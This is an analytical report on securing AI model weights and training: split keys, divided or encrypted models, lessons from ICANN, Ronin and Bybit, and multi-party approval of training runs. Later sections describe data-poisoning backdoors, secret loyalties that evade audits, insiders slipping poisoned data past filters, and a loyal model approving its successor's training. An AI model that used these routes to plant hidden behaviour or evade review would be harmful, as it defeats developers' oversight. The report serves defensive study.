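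Nevo recommends that the US government own highly secure data centres and operate them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. This could greatly improve protection against foreign spies, but it would also give a head of government physical control over the weights. The proposal would therefore suit someone who worries more about theft than about a domestic seizure of power.

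### Delay, staff and recovery

Key custody slows work down. At SL4, RAND would make engineers wait at least 24 hours before changing the code that gives access to the weights, so that colleagues have time to notice a malicious change. It would also require a security team of about 100 people, whereas SL3 requires two dozen or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* observes that responding to a suspected break-in is also expensive, because costly chips may stand idle.

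Secure facilities are expensive and less flexible. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a more limited design for running finished models, which developers could build with proven technology. Its operators would have to accept fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access.

Recovering from lost shares may be the hardest problem, and it is familiar to cryptocurrency owners. At SL5, RAND would allow no other way to retrieve a key. If the model's owners lost too many shares, they would lose access to every encrypted copy and might have to train the model again. They could keep a spare key under a separate scheme, but a captor would then attack whichever scheme was weaker. They might also rescue the weights from a machine still running the model, but only if that machine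 could release them, which a secure enclave should prevent.

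## Models that no participant holds in full

Even if many people hold shares of a key, the complete weights still appear on the machines that run the model. An alternative is to divide the model itself, so that each participant only ever has part of it. Engineers already split models across machines because the largest ones do not fit on one chip. Each layer of a neural network takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, so different machines can handle successive blocks of layers, called stages. One company usually owns all the machines, but if the stages belonged to different organisations, none of them would have the whole model.

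A patient thief could still join under one name, copy one stage of the model, leave, and rejoin under other names until they had every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by altering the stages periodically, so that stages copied at different times do not work together.

### Altering the pieces without altering the model

Suppose the first stage ends by multiplying its signals x by a grid of weights (a matrix) V, and the second stage begins by multiplying the result by another matrix, U. The holder of the first stage picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹. Multiplying by T and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so

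x V U = x V (T T⁻¹) U = x (V T) (T⁻¹ U)

The first holder replaces V with V T, the second replaces U with T⁻¹ U, and both delete T. This changes each holder's weights, but the two stages together still give the same answer.

In a small example, the first stage sends the numbers 2 and 3, and the second stage multiplies them by its weights 4 and 5 and adds the results to get 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The first transform is a quarter turn, which changes any pair (a, b) to (−b, a), and the second transform swaps the two numbers. For these two transforms, the signals and the weights happen to change by the same rule.

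| Pieces in use | Signals | Weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 23 |
| Both after the first transform | −3, 2 | −5, 4 | 23 |
| Both after the second transform | 2, −3 | 4, −5 | 23 |
| First stage from before the swap, second from after it | −3, 2 | 4, −5 | −22 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, each list has 2,048 numbers. Long and colleagues mostly use rotations and reflections, which keep rounding errors small because they do not stretch the signals. To realign two pieces copied at different times, a thief needs the combined effect of every transform made between those times. Participants see only the transforms made while they are serving, so they can realign pieces one step apart but no further. Newcomers must wait two steps before serving, which stops anyone from leaving and rejoining on consecutive steps.

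### Costs and attempted thefts

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Llama 3.2 1B and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With 32-bit numbers, the models' perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. In the 16-bit formats that save memory, rounding errors accumulated until the models became unusable, so each participant must keep a more precise copy on disk and apply the transforms to that copy.

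With a transform every 30 seconds, Llama took about 3% longer to answer and needed 10% more GPU memory. Training took 1.6% longer, although this was measured only on versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The method works with a training algorithm called Muon but not with the widely used Adam, because Adam stores squared values, and squaring removes the signs needed to transform them correctly.

The researchers then tried to rebuild a model from mismatched pieces by training it further. At first the stitched model was about as bad as one with random weights. Bringing it back to roughly the original's quality took at least 60% of the tokens (words or parts of words) needed to train from scratch, and reaching a somewhat higher standard took about 80%. On these figures, stealing the pieces saves at most 40% of the cost of training, and a thief who cannot pay for the other 60% does not get a useful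 model.

That conclusion holds only if further training is the thief's best method. Long and colleagues also consider a thief who feeds the same input through the model at two different times and compares the signals to work out the missing transform. They expect participants to catch this by checking for unusual signals. But a thief may not need identical inputs. A rotation changes the directions in which signals vary most but not how strongly they vary, so a thief who had recorded enough ordinary traffic at both times might recover much of the transform by matching those directions. Long and colleagues report no test of this.

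They ran every test on a single machine, using models with at most about 1.6 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. They also work for Pluralis Research, which wants people to pool their computers and share the income from the resulting models. That business fails if contributors can leave with a free copy of the model, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

### The odds of collecting every piece

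In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, some signals bypass each layer. As a result, each stage's weights depend on the transforms at both of its boundaries, and a thief cannot collect matching neighbours one pair at a time. The thief must copy every stage within three consecutive steps and then convert all the pieces to the middle step. Long and colleagues estimate the probability of this as

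(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Here T is the number of steps (no longer a matrix), p is the fraction of machines that the thief controls, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. The thief has R chances at a given stage in each step, or 3R in three steps, so the probability of getting it is roughly 3pR. The probability of getting all S stages is then (3pR)^S, and T steps contain T − 2 runs of three consecutive steps.

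With p = 0.01, R = 4, S = 16 and T = 1,000,000 (almost a year at 30 seconds a step), the bracket is 0.12 and the result is about 2 in a billion. At p = 0.1, the bracket is 1.2 and the formula gives 18 million, which cannot be a probability, because the approximation assumes small p. The last column uses the longer expression behind the approximation, which Long and colleagues also give.

| Thief's share of the machines | 3pR | Approximation | Longer expression |
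|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 2 in a billion | 0.8 in a billion |
| 3% | 0.36 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.6 | Over 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 1.2 | Over 100% | Practically certain |

At 10%, the thief has about a 0.5% chance in any three steps and would probably succeed within hours. This assumes the system reshuffles the machines at every step. Long and colleagues suggest leaving machines where they are, which would slow the thief.

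They describe their security as resting on an honest majority, but in this example it fails even when 95% of the machines are honest. They advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2. With four copies of each stage, this means that no attacker may control more than 1.7% of the machines. Extra copies protect against breakdowns but lower this limit.

Random assignment therefore suits a large number of participants. If ten institutions of equal size ran a model together, each would control 10% of the machines and could probably collect the whole model. They could instead agree that each institution will only ever serve one stage, so a thief would have to capture a holder of every stage. But the model needs all its stages to run, so if each of 16 stages had a single holder, any one of them could stop the model. If each holder were independently unavailable 5% of the time, the model would be down 56% of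 the time. Four holders per stage would reduce the downtime to about 0.01%, but this would take 64 holders, and a thief could copy each stage from any of four.

Whoever controls slot assignment could also give their own machines every stage at once. The transforms would not stop them from assembling the model, because all the pieces would come from the same step. The software supplier could similarly issue an update that makes every machine send its stage to one address. Either method would probably be easier for an attacker than infiltrating the pool of participants.

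### Computing with numbers that nobody can read

Two older cryptographic methods could hide the weights even from the machines using them. In one, secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together while each sees only shares of the numbers involved. For example, two servers could each hold one share of every weight, with the two shares adding up to the true value.

Adding shared numbers is easy, because each server adds its own shares. Multiplying them takes preparation. Suppose a weight is 6 and an input is 5, and neither server knows either number. A dealer has already given the servers shares of two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and of their product, 8. The servers combine their shares to reveal the weight minus the first random number, 6 − 4 = 2, and the input minus the second, 5 − 2 = 3. These differences tell them nothing about the weight or the input, provided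 that the random numbers stay secret and the arithmetic is modular, as in Shamir's scheme. The product is then

6 × 5 = (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 4) + 8 = 30

Each server has the revealed values, 2 and 3, and a share of every other value, so it can compute its share of the answer. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

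*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B this way on two powerful graphics cards, one for each server. Processing 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and used 160 gigabytes of prepared material. The system hides the user's request but by default treats the weights as public, and hiding them too would probably take more resources. Its security also depends on the two servers following the rules and never pooling what they have. A dealer who kept the random numbers could unmask everything. Adding servers would make collusion harder but slow the computation. In tests with small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, even with no time spent sending messages.

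Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. ElGamal allows a limited form of this, because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their product. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate everything a language model computes. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the machine has to refresh it, and refreshing is slow.

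In February 2026, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds to generate each token with Llama 3 8B. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours. Reading a request is faster per token, because the machine can process all its tokens together. Themis, an open-source system (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), took 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one NVIDIA H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds in November, or 25.3 seconds with eight chips.

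These three systems protect the user's request from the company that runs the model, but they offer no protection against someone trying to steal or seize the model, because the company's server still holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights.

Other researchers encrypt the model instead. In Ren, Liu and colleagues' *PrivDNN* (2026), the owner encrypts the most important parts of a network and sends the whole network to the user, who runs it and returns the encrypted results for the owner to decrypt. Leaving the rest unencrypted cut time and memory by up to 97% in tests on image classifiers. The owner still has the complete model and the only key. Several holders could share that key by threshold decryption, but they would have to take part every time somebody used the model.

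A faster compromise uses one trusted chip and several untrusted ones. MOSAIC, a 2026 design by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, hides the weights and the request behind random masks, gives the large multiplications to the untrusted chips, and removes the masks on the trusted one. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted chip's share of the work takes 43 milliseconds per token with Qwen 2.5 72B. The system presented in *Maverick* generates tokens at least ten times faster overall but does not hide the weights. MOSAIC does not check the untrusted chips' work, so a captor who controlled them could corrupt the answers. Because MOSAIC depends on the trusted chip, it also has the same weak points as an enclave.

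### Whether a leading developer would agree

Purely cryptographic methods are currently too slow for most uses. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey, describes them as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, and most researchers have tested them only on models far smaller than Llama 3 8B. Training a leading model this way would be even harder.

Unextractable Protocol Models are fast enough to appeal to developers, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting the weights for safety problems or disabling the model. They also acknowledge that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish measurements of it. A developer that wants to study a model's internal workings, correct its faults and withdraw it if necessary would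 probably find such monitoring a poor substitute. Sending signals between organisations would also break the draft SL5 standard's rule against direct connections between weight enclaves.

A developer that rents computers from several cloud companies might accept a narrower version, in which it divides a running copy of the model among them so that no single company's administrators could take the whole model. The developer would keep a complete copy elsewhere under a split key, and could still test and retrain it. This would protect against a dishonest cloud company, but not against the developer's own chief executive.

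Hidden weights, like an enclave, would not stop someone who seizes control of the model and only wants to give it instructions. The holders of the stages could refuse to take part, but they see only scrambled numbers, so they cannot tell whether the model is helping to plan a coup or doing something harmless. Ma, Li and Schmid similarly warn that private computation could make abuse harder to detect. They suggest controlling who has access, limiting how much each user can ask, and checking answers when the system reveals them, but whoever runs those checks could exempt themselves.

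## How split keys have worked for the internet, elections and cryptocurrency

Split keys have a longer record outside AI. Organisations have used them to protect the internet's naming system, a scholarly society's ballots and billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Some of these arrangements have failed in instructive ways.

### The key at the root of the internet's names

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an answer. The root of the system authenticates the key for .org, which in turn authenticates the key for example.org. This chain starts with the root key signing key, which computers around the world trust directly. Anyone who seized this key and could tamper with a victim's network traffic could forge the answer for any name that relies on these signatures.

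ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, has kept this key since 2010 through its IANA team. The key sits inside hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to present smart cards to activate a module. Another seven people hold recovery shares, which can open the encrypted backups if every module fails.

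| | Crypto officers at each site | Recovery share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to act | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Needed to block | 5 | 3 |
| What each person keeps | The metal key to a deposit box on site, which contains the smart card | A smart card with a share |
| When they act | At one or two ceremonies a year | After a disaster |

The holders must not be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that uses the root's everyday signing key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country. The officers at each site come from seven different countries, and only the United States has two recovery share holders, so no government could assemble a quorum from its own citizens.

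However, the location of the sites matters more than the officers' nationalities. The officers' cards never leave the site, and they all use the same PIN, which is written in the policy. Anyone who could open the safes and deposit boxes could therefore activate the key without any officers. Both sites are in the United States, so the US government could physically seize everything needed to activate the key.

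ICANN accepts some of this risk because it can replace a key it knows is compromised. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), explains that ICANN's main worry is secret access. The officers serve as witnesses at least as much as key holders.

### A public ceremony

About four times a year, ICANN uses the key to sign three months' worth of Verisign's everyday keys. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires about a dozen people. An administrator follows a written script while a witness records every departure from it. Two other employees each open one safe. An outside auditor and a Verisign representative attend alongside the three officers. ICANN streams the event and publishes the software, and participants can interrupt if they have concerns. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one officer describes checking the serial numbers and seals on the equipment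 bags.

The signatures also expire. The policy normally limits each one to 21 days, and none may extend more than 180 days into the future. Someone who corrupted a single ceremony without taking the key itself would gain at most a few months of authority.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a locksmith was replacing the locks on the two safes when one safe would not open. The ceremony needed the contents of both, so the broken lock stopped it however many officers had come. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40*, the ceremony began at 01:00 UTC on 16 February, four days late in UTC.

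Three officers were able to stay, as one of them recounts in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), and three was the quorum. With one fewer, ICANN might have had to reconvene later or change its plans for the Virginia site. Internet users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was preparing signatures for April to June, and ICANN still had about six weeks before they were needed.

The pandemic was a harder test because ICANN had spread its officers around the world to make collusion difficult, and none of them could safely travel to the April ceremony. ICANN considered using their cards without them, if necessary by drilling open the deposit boxes. On a public mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

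Four officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles. Seven staff members held the ceremony while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* announced the plan beforehand and invited the public to watch.

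Employees of one organisation had everything needed to use the key, so the quorum was only a formality and only publicity still protected the key. This seems defensible for a key that ICANN can replace. The arrangement also set a pattern for emergencies. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff who cannot get the officers or their metal keys in time to drill open the boxes, provided they film it. Someone trying to seize control from inside ICANN would have a reason to create such an emergency, although doing so unnoticed would be difficult.

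### The cryptologists who locked themselves out

In autumn 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society for people who study codes and encryption, voted online to fill seven posts. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three had to take part. In a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, the association said this was to prevent any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

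Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, as Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025) reported. One trustee had permanently lost their key, so nobody could count the ballots. The association called it an honest mistake, cancelled the election and immediately started another, which ran until 20 December. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reported that the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for the rerun, and replaced the trustee, who had resigned.

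heise online's *WTF* infers that the cryptologists had considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. For three trustees, the assumptions used earlier (a 10% chance of capturing each holder and a 5% chance that each is unavailable) give these odds:

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3, the original rule | 0.1% | 14% |
| 2-of-3, the new rule | 2.8% | 0.7% |
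| 3-of-5, for comparison | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The new rule makes a lockout about twenty times less likely but collusion much easier. Adding two trustees would have made both lockout and collusion less likely than under the new rule, if the association could have found two more people as independent as the first three. The replacement trustee was Michel Abdalla, and the IACR election page lists him as the association's president, with a term expiring that year. His selection does not suggest any misconduct, but a small society that needs a trustee quickly will tend to choose from its existing officers.

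The unanimity rule also gave each trustee a veto over the election. A trustee who wanted to stop the vote could have claimed to have lost their key, and nobody could have proved otherwise.

A simple test during the voting might have revealed the loss earlier, but it would not have recovered the key, because the 3-of-3 threshold required every share. ICANN makes its recovery share holders prove every year that they still have their shares. It needs only five of the seven shares to recover its key, so an annual check can reveal a loss while there is still time to issue new ones.

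### Ronin: nine keys and one company

Ronin is a blockchain, or shared public ledger, that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which held their coins on another blockchain and released them when five of nine key holders approved a withdrawal. In March 2022, thieves got five of the keys and stole coins worth around $600 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

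Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. The fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's token holders. According to Sky Mavis, the DAO let the company sign on its behalf in November 2021 because traffic was heavy. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. Intruders who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore produce all five signatures.

At Ronin, as at ICANN in April 2020, people under pressure to keep a service running took the shortcut of letting one organisation act for an absent key holder. ICANN did this in public and for a single ceremony, while the permission at Ronin remained in place for months after it was no longer needed.

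The loan was only part of the problem. Suppose again that a captor has a 10% chance of capturing each independent organisation, and that capturing Sky Mavis gives them every signature it can produce.

| Who controls the nine keys | Approvals needed | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent holders | 5 | 0.09% |
| Sky Mavis has four, five others have one each | 5 | 4.1% |
| Sky Mavis can sign with five | 5 | 10% |
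| Sky Mavis has four, five others have one each | 8 | 0.005% |

Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys. This made capture about 46 times more likely than the formal five-of-nine rule implies, because anyone who captured the company needed only one of the other five keys. Once Sky Mavis could also sign for a fifth key, capturing the company alone was enough.

After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight keys. The last row shows how much harder this made capture, but it also meant that Sky Mavis, with four keys, could block every withdrawal on its own, and so could any two of the other key holders together. Sky Mavis also set out to recruit more key holders, which was a better remedy.

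Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to make a large withdrawal. The bridge's records were public throughout, but apparently nobody had the job of watching them. ICANN's cameras and published scripts would be equally useless if nobody watched the footage or read the scripts.

### Bybit: several signers and one false picture

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without taking the signers' keys. Bybit kept a large reserve of coins in a wallet that required several people's approval, using software from another company, Safe. The thieves had compromised Safe's systems and altered the page that Bybit's staff saw. The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, believed they were approving a routine transfer, but they were handing the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

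Ronin's problem was who held the keys, while Bybit's signers all relied on the same display. The Bybit theft would have worked even if the signers had been strangers on different continents with perfectly guarded keys. Each signer's hardware device also showed the transaction, but in a form that was hard for a person to interpret. More signers looking at the same page would probably have approved it too. Each may also have been reassured by the earlier approvals, much as Sah and Stiglitz expect of screeners who know that somebody else is checking.

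ICANN's ceremony is better protected here. Before signing, staff compare digital fingerprints of the file. IANA also requires evidence that the keys to be signed came from Verisign, either through a link to the previous set or a separate channel. The officers in the room share one screen, but outsiders can examine the published results afterwards.

People who approve the release of AI weights would face the same danger, because they might see a request for an approved program while the machine prepares to run a different one. Each holder could compute the program's fingerprint on their own computer, with software from a different supplier, and compare it with one that the reviewers had sent separately. This would catch a substitution like Bybit's, but not anything harmful in the program that the reviewers had missed.

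### Replacing a key and recalling a copy

In October 2026, ICANN changed the root key for only the second time. It had published the new key 21 months earlier, in January 2025, so that computers could learn to trust it before the change. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, JPRS, ICANN reported that the change went as planned, although some systems were affected. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found scattered faults, including mail servers running older software and a router that recognised only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

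The change supports ICANN's claim that it can replace the key, but it was a planned change. After a theft, ICANN could not wait two years, because the thief would benefit for as long as computers trusted the stolen key. But a sudden switch would cut off many computers that had not yet learned the new key. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* provides for such a switch, which ICANN has never had to make.

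A stolen root key becomes worthless once computers stop trusting it, but a developer cannot revoke stolen model weights. The thief's copy loses value only as better models appear, and it may remain dangerous long after that.

Stealing coins differs from stealing model weights because a thief can take each coin only once, and the public ledger shows where it goes next. Even so, two months after the Bybit theft, Zhou reported that about 69% of the money was still traceable but only about 4% was frozen. Stolen money can also be replaced, as when Sky Mavis raised funds from investors to repay its users. Copied weights leave no trail on a public ledger, and the thief can go on copying them. Ronin's owners took six days to discover their loss, but an AI developer might never discover that its weights had been copied.

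A custody scheme for weights therefore cannot rely on detection as heavily as ICANN's does. Filming an employee who drills open a deposit box is a reasonable safeguard if the worst outcome is having to issue a new key. If the box gave access to the weights of a dangerous model, the film would mostly help prosecute the thief after the weights had been taken.

The root key is a closer precedent for AI control points that an owner can restore after a seizure. Two examples are the key that signs approved software for a data centre and the authority to say which version of a model is genuine. Someone who seized either could do serious damage, but the owner could issue a new key and restore a clean version if somebody noticed in time. Operators would also use these keys much less often than they start up copies of a model, so it would be practical to require a quorum of outsiders, a script and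 a public recording each time.

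## Multi-party authorisation of training runs

Whoever controls training can remove a model's safeguards or give it a secret loyalty, and customers then receive the altered model through the normal channels. Securing the model's weights does not prevent this, because the change happens during training. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat this as a failure of integrity rather than confidentiality, and argue that companies and governments have given it too little attention.

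Tampering with a model may take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) in models with up to 13 billion weights. Outsiders can leave such text where a developer will collect it, but they cannot tell whether it will get past the developer's filters. An insider who works on post-training, the stages after the first large run, can study the filters and write data that gets past them. Executives are even harder to stop because they can often override security controls.

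Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action needs approval from several people or bodies, ideally enforced by the computers themselves. It is useful before a training run because testing the finished model may come too late. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models given secret loyalties to test audits that see only a model's answers, and according to the title, the loyalties went undetected. That is a reason to have several people check what goes into a model before training starts.

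### From proposal to approved weights

For a training run, the rule could work like this:

1. A team writes a proposal that states the purpose, the starting weights, the data, the code, the settings and the computing budget.
2. A program computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the whole package. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and nobody can feasibly build a different package with the same one.
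3. Approvers in different parts of the organisation, and perhaps outside it, examine the package, recompute the fingerprint on their own computers and sign it with their private keys.
4. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, counts the signatures and takes the fingerprint of what it is about to run. If the two match, it releases the approved amount of computing and no more.
5. A log that nobody can edit records the run. Anyone may pause the run, but a change to the data or code needs new signatures.
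6. When training ends, the system takes a fingerprint of the finished weights, links it to the approved package and sends copies to several places that the training team does not control. Machines that serve customers refuse any weights whose fingerprint is missing from the record.

An attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the genuine one. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) the most promising defence against this. But a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the weights since training ended, so a model that learned a secret loyalty from its training data would still pass the check.

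A dishonest operator might also train on one set of data and log another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which a data centre that both sides trust re-runs parts of the training to see whether they produce the recorded result. If inspectors re-run 100 of 1,000 logged segments at random, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one falsified segment when there are ten, but only a 10% chance when there is one. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing large-scale substitution of data than a small amount of poisoned data.

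Some of the tools for multi-party authorisation already exist. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sets out what a signed training record can cover, including the data, code, software versions, settings, type of chip and fingerprints of the output. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that accepts a training job from an engineer, runs it itself and issues a signed record that others can check. The system handles tables and images, and is still far from handling a leading language model.

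### Dividing the work of training

Signatures help less if one person prepares everything the approvers see. Forethought recommends separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that nobody controls all of it. One team would write the model's rules, a second would write code that turns any set of rules into training examples, a third would use that code to make the examples for this model, and a fourth would run the training.

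Someone in the first team who wanted a model loyal to the chief executive would have to write that in a document the other teams read. Someone in the third team could slip in examples of that loyalty, but reviewers could compare them with the rules. If the fourth team swapped the data, the fingerprint would no longer match.

Forethought accepts that two people in the right places could still defeat this, with one writing the malicious code and the other approving it. It also wants separate human teams to keep control of the different stages even after AI can do all the work. Otherwise one executive could direct the AI workers at every stage, and the four teams would be separate in name only. The teams would also have little independence if one person could fire all four team leaders.

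Some poisoned data would pass even an honest check against the rules. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack that an AI judge failed to filter out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither. Approvers therefore need to know who produced the data and with what tools, as well as what it contains.

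### More computing, more signatures

Forethought suggests that projects using large amounts of computing should need more people's approval and a deeper review than small experiments, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards, or a secret loyalty that others cannot detect. It does not specify the computing thresholds for these requirements.

Cheap fine-tuning is the obvious hole. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a common rule of thumb is six for each weight and each token of data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens would then take

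6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A training job that could be enough to strip out a model's refusals would take sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips about 13 minutes at half their top speed. If the model's original training run used 10 trillion tokens, it took a million times as much computing. Any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary experiments will also exempt a job like this.

Forethought recognises that the problem arises because technical staff fine-tune models all the time. It suggests logging all fine-tuning, testing models automatically afterwards, and deciding case by case whether to make versions without safeguards, perhaps deleting them after use. It also says the tests might be gamed and the problem needs more research.

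A better rule would probably depend on which model the training job alters and where the result will go. Any change to a model that other people will use, however small, would need the full set of signatures, while a throwaway experiment on a weak model would need none. The list of approved fingerprints on the serving machines could enforce this for models served to customers. It would not stop an insider from fine-tuning a private copy of a strong model and using it on research chips. To prevent that, the developer has to use the split keys to control who can load the strong model.

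Splitting a run into smaller ones is easier to deal with. Suppose runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more need five signatures and smaller ones need two. A team could do ten runs of 10²³ FLOP with only two signatures each, starting each run where the last one stopped. But every proposal includes the fingerprint of its starting weights, so the scheduler can add up the computation used to train all the earlier versions and require five signatures once the total reaches the threshold.

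In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews evasions that simply adding up training computation would miss. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers, enlarge a model after its first training, or spend the extra computation when the model answers questions. A customer can also split the work among several cloud companies. The scheduler could count the computation used to generate synthetic data if the team declares where the data came from, but it cannot count chips that the company has rented elsewhere without disclosing it.

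### Approvers who sign without reading

Software companies already have a rule that someone other than the author should check each code change, and AI is putting that rule under strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

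| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who left no comment may still have read the code carefully. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring about sabotage, because developers tend to notice ordinary bugs, but a secret loyalty is designed to stay hidden.

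Reviewers' expectations also affect how carefully they check. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the drafts under review were wrong 30% of the time. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the error always corrected it.

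Almost every training run proposal will be honest, so the people who approve them may stop reading each one carefully. Suppose three approvers each have an independent 80% chance of spotting a malicious change if they read the proposal. If all three read it, the change gets through 0.8% of the time. If each reads only a random half of the proposals they sign, it gets through 22% of the time, slightly more often than the 20% for a single approver who reads everything.

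A company could plant flawed proposals to keep approvers alert, and dismiss approvers who repeatedly miss the flaws. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted defects can make detection look better than it is. A more basic way to keep approvers alert is to send them fewer requests.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI can read everything, which no committee will do, and it notices things people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that about 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

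However, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Three AI signatures are therefore a weaker check than three independent ones. The overlap could be much worse in a deliberate attack. If a developer uses its current model to check the training of the next one, a current model with a secret loyalty could approve training that passes that loyalty on.

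An AI reviewer from a rival developer would be more independent, but the company would have to give a competitor's model access to its data and code. The company could run that model inside its own secure facility. The approvers might also withhold the team's description of the job from the reviewer at first. *Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI code reviewers' ability to find faults, but warning the reviewers about the descriptions did not.

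This suggests letting AI reviewers stop a job and send it to a person, but not letting them supply any of the signatures required for a major run. If an AI reviewer wrongly blocks a job, the company loses some time, and a person can correct the mistake.

### What approval would cost

Suppose a developer starts about 500 training jobs a week. The figures below are guesses, chosen to show which kinds of job would create the work.

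| Kind of job | Jobs a week | Signatures each | Hours per signature | Reviewers' hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, checked automatically | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium-sized experiment | 40 | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| Change to a model for release | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Main training run, one every four weeks | 0.25 | 5 | 40 | 50 |

This comes to about 108 signatures and 238 hours a week. If a reviewer can concentrate for 30 hours a week, the developer needs eight full-time reviewers, which a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford. Requiring two one-hour reviews of all 500 jobs would take 33 people, most of them reading about trivial experiments. If AI doubled the number of jobs under the same rules, the work would double too, as it did for each reviewer at the company He and colleagues studied.

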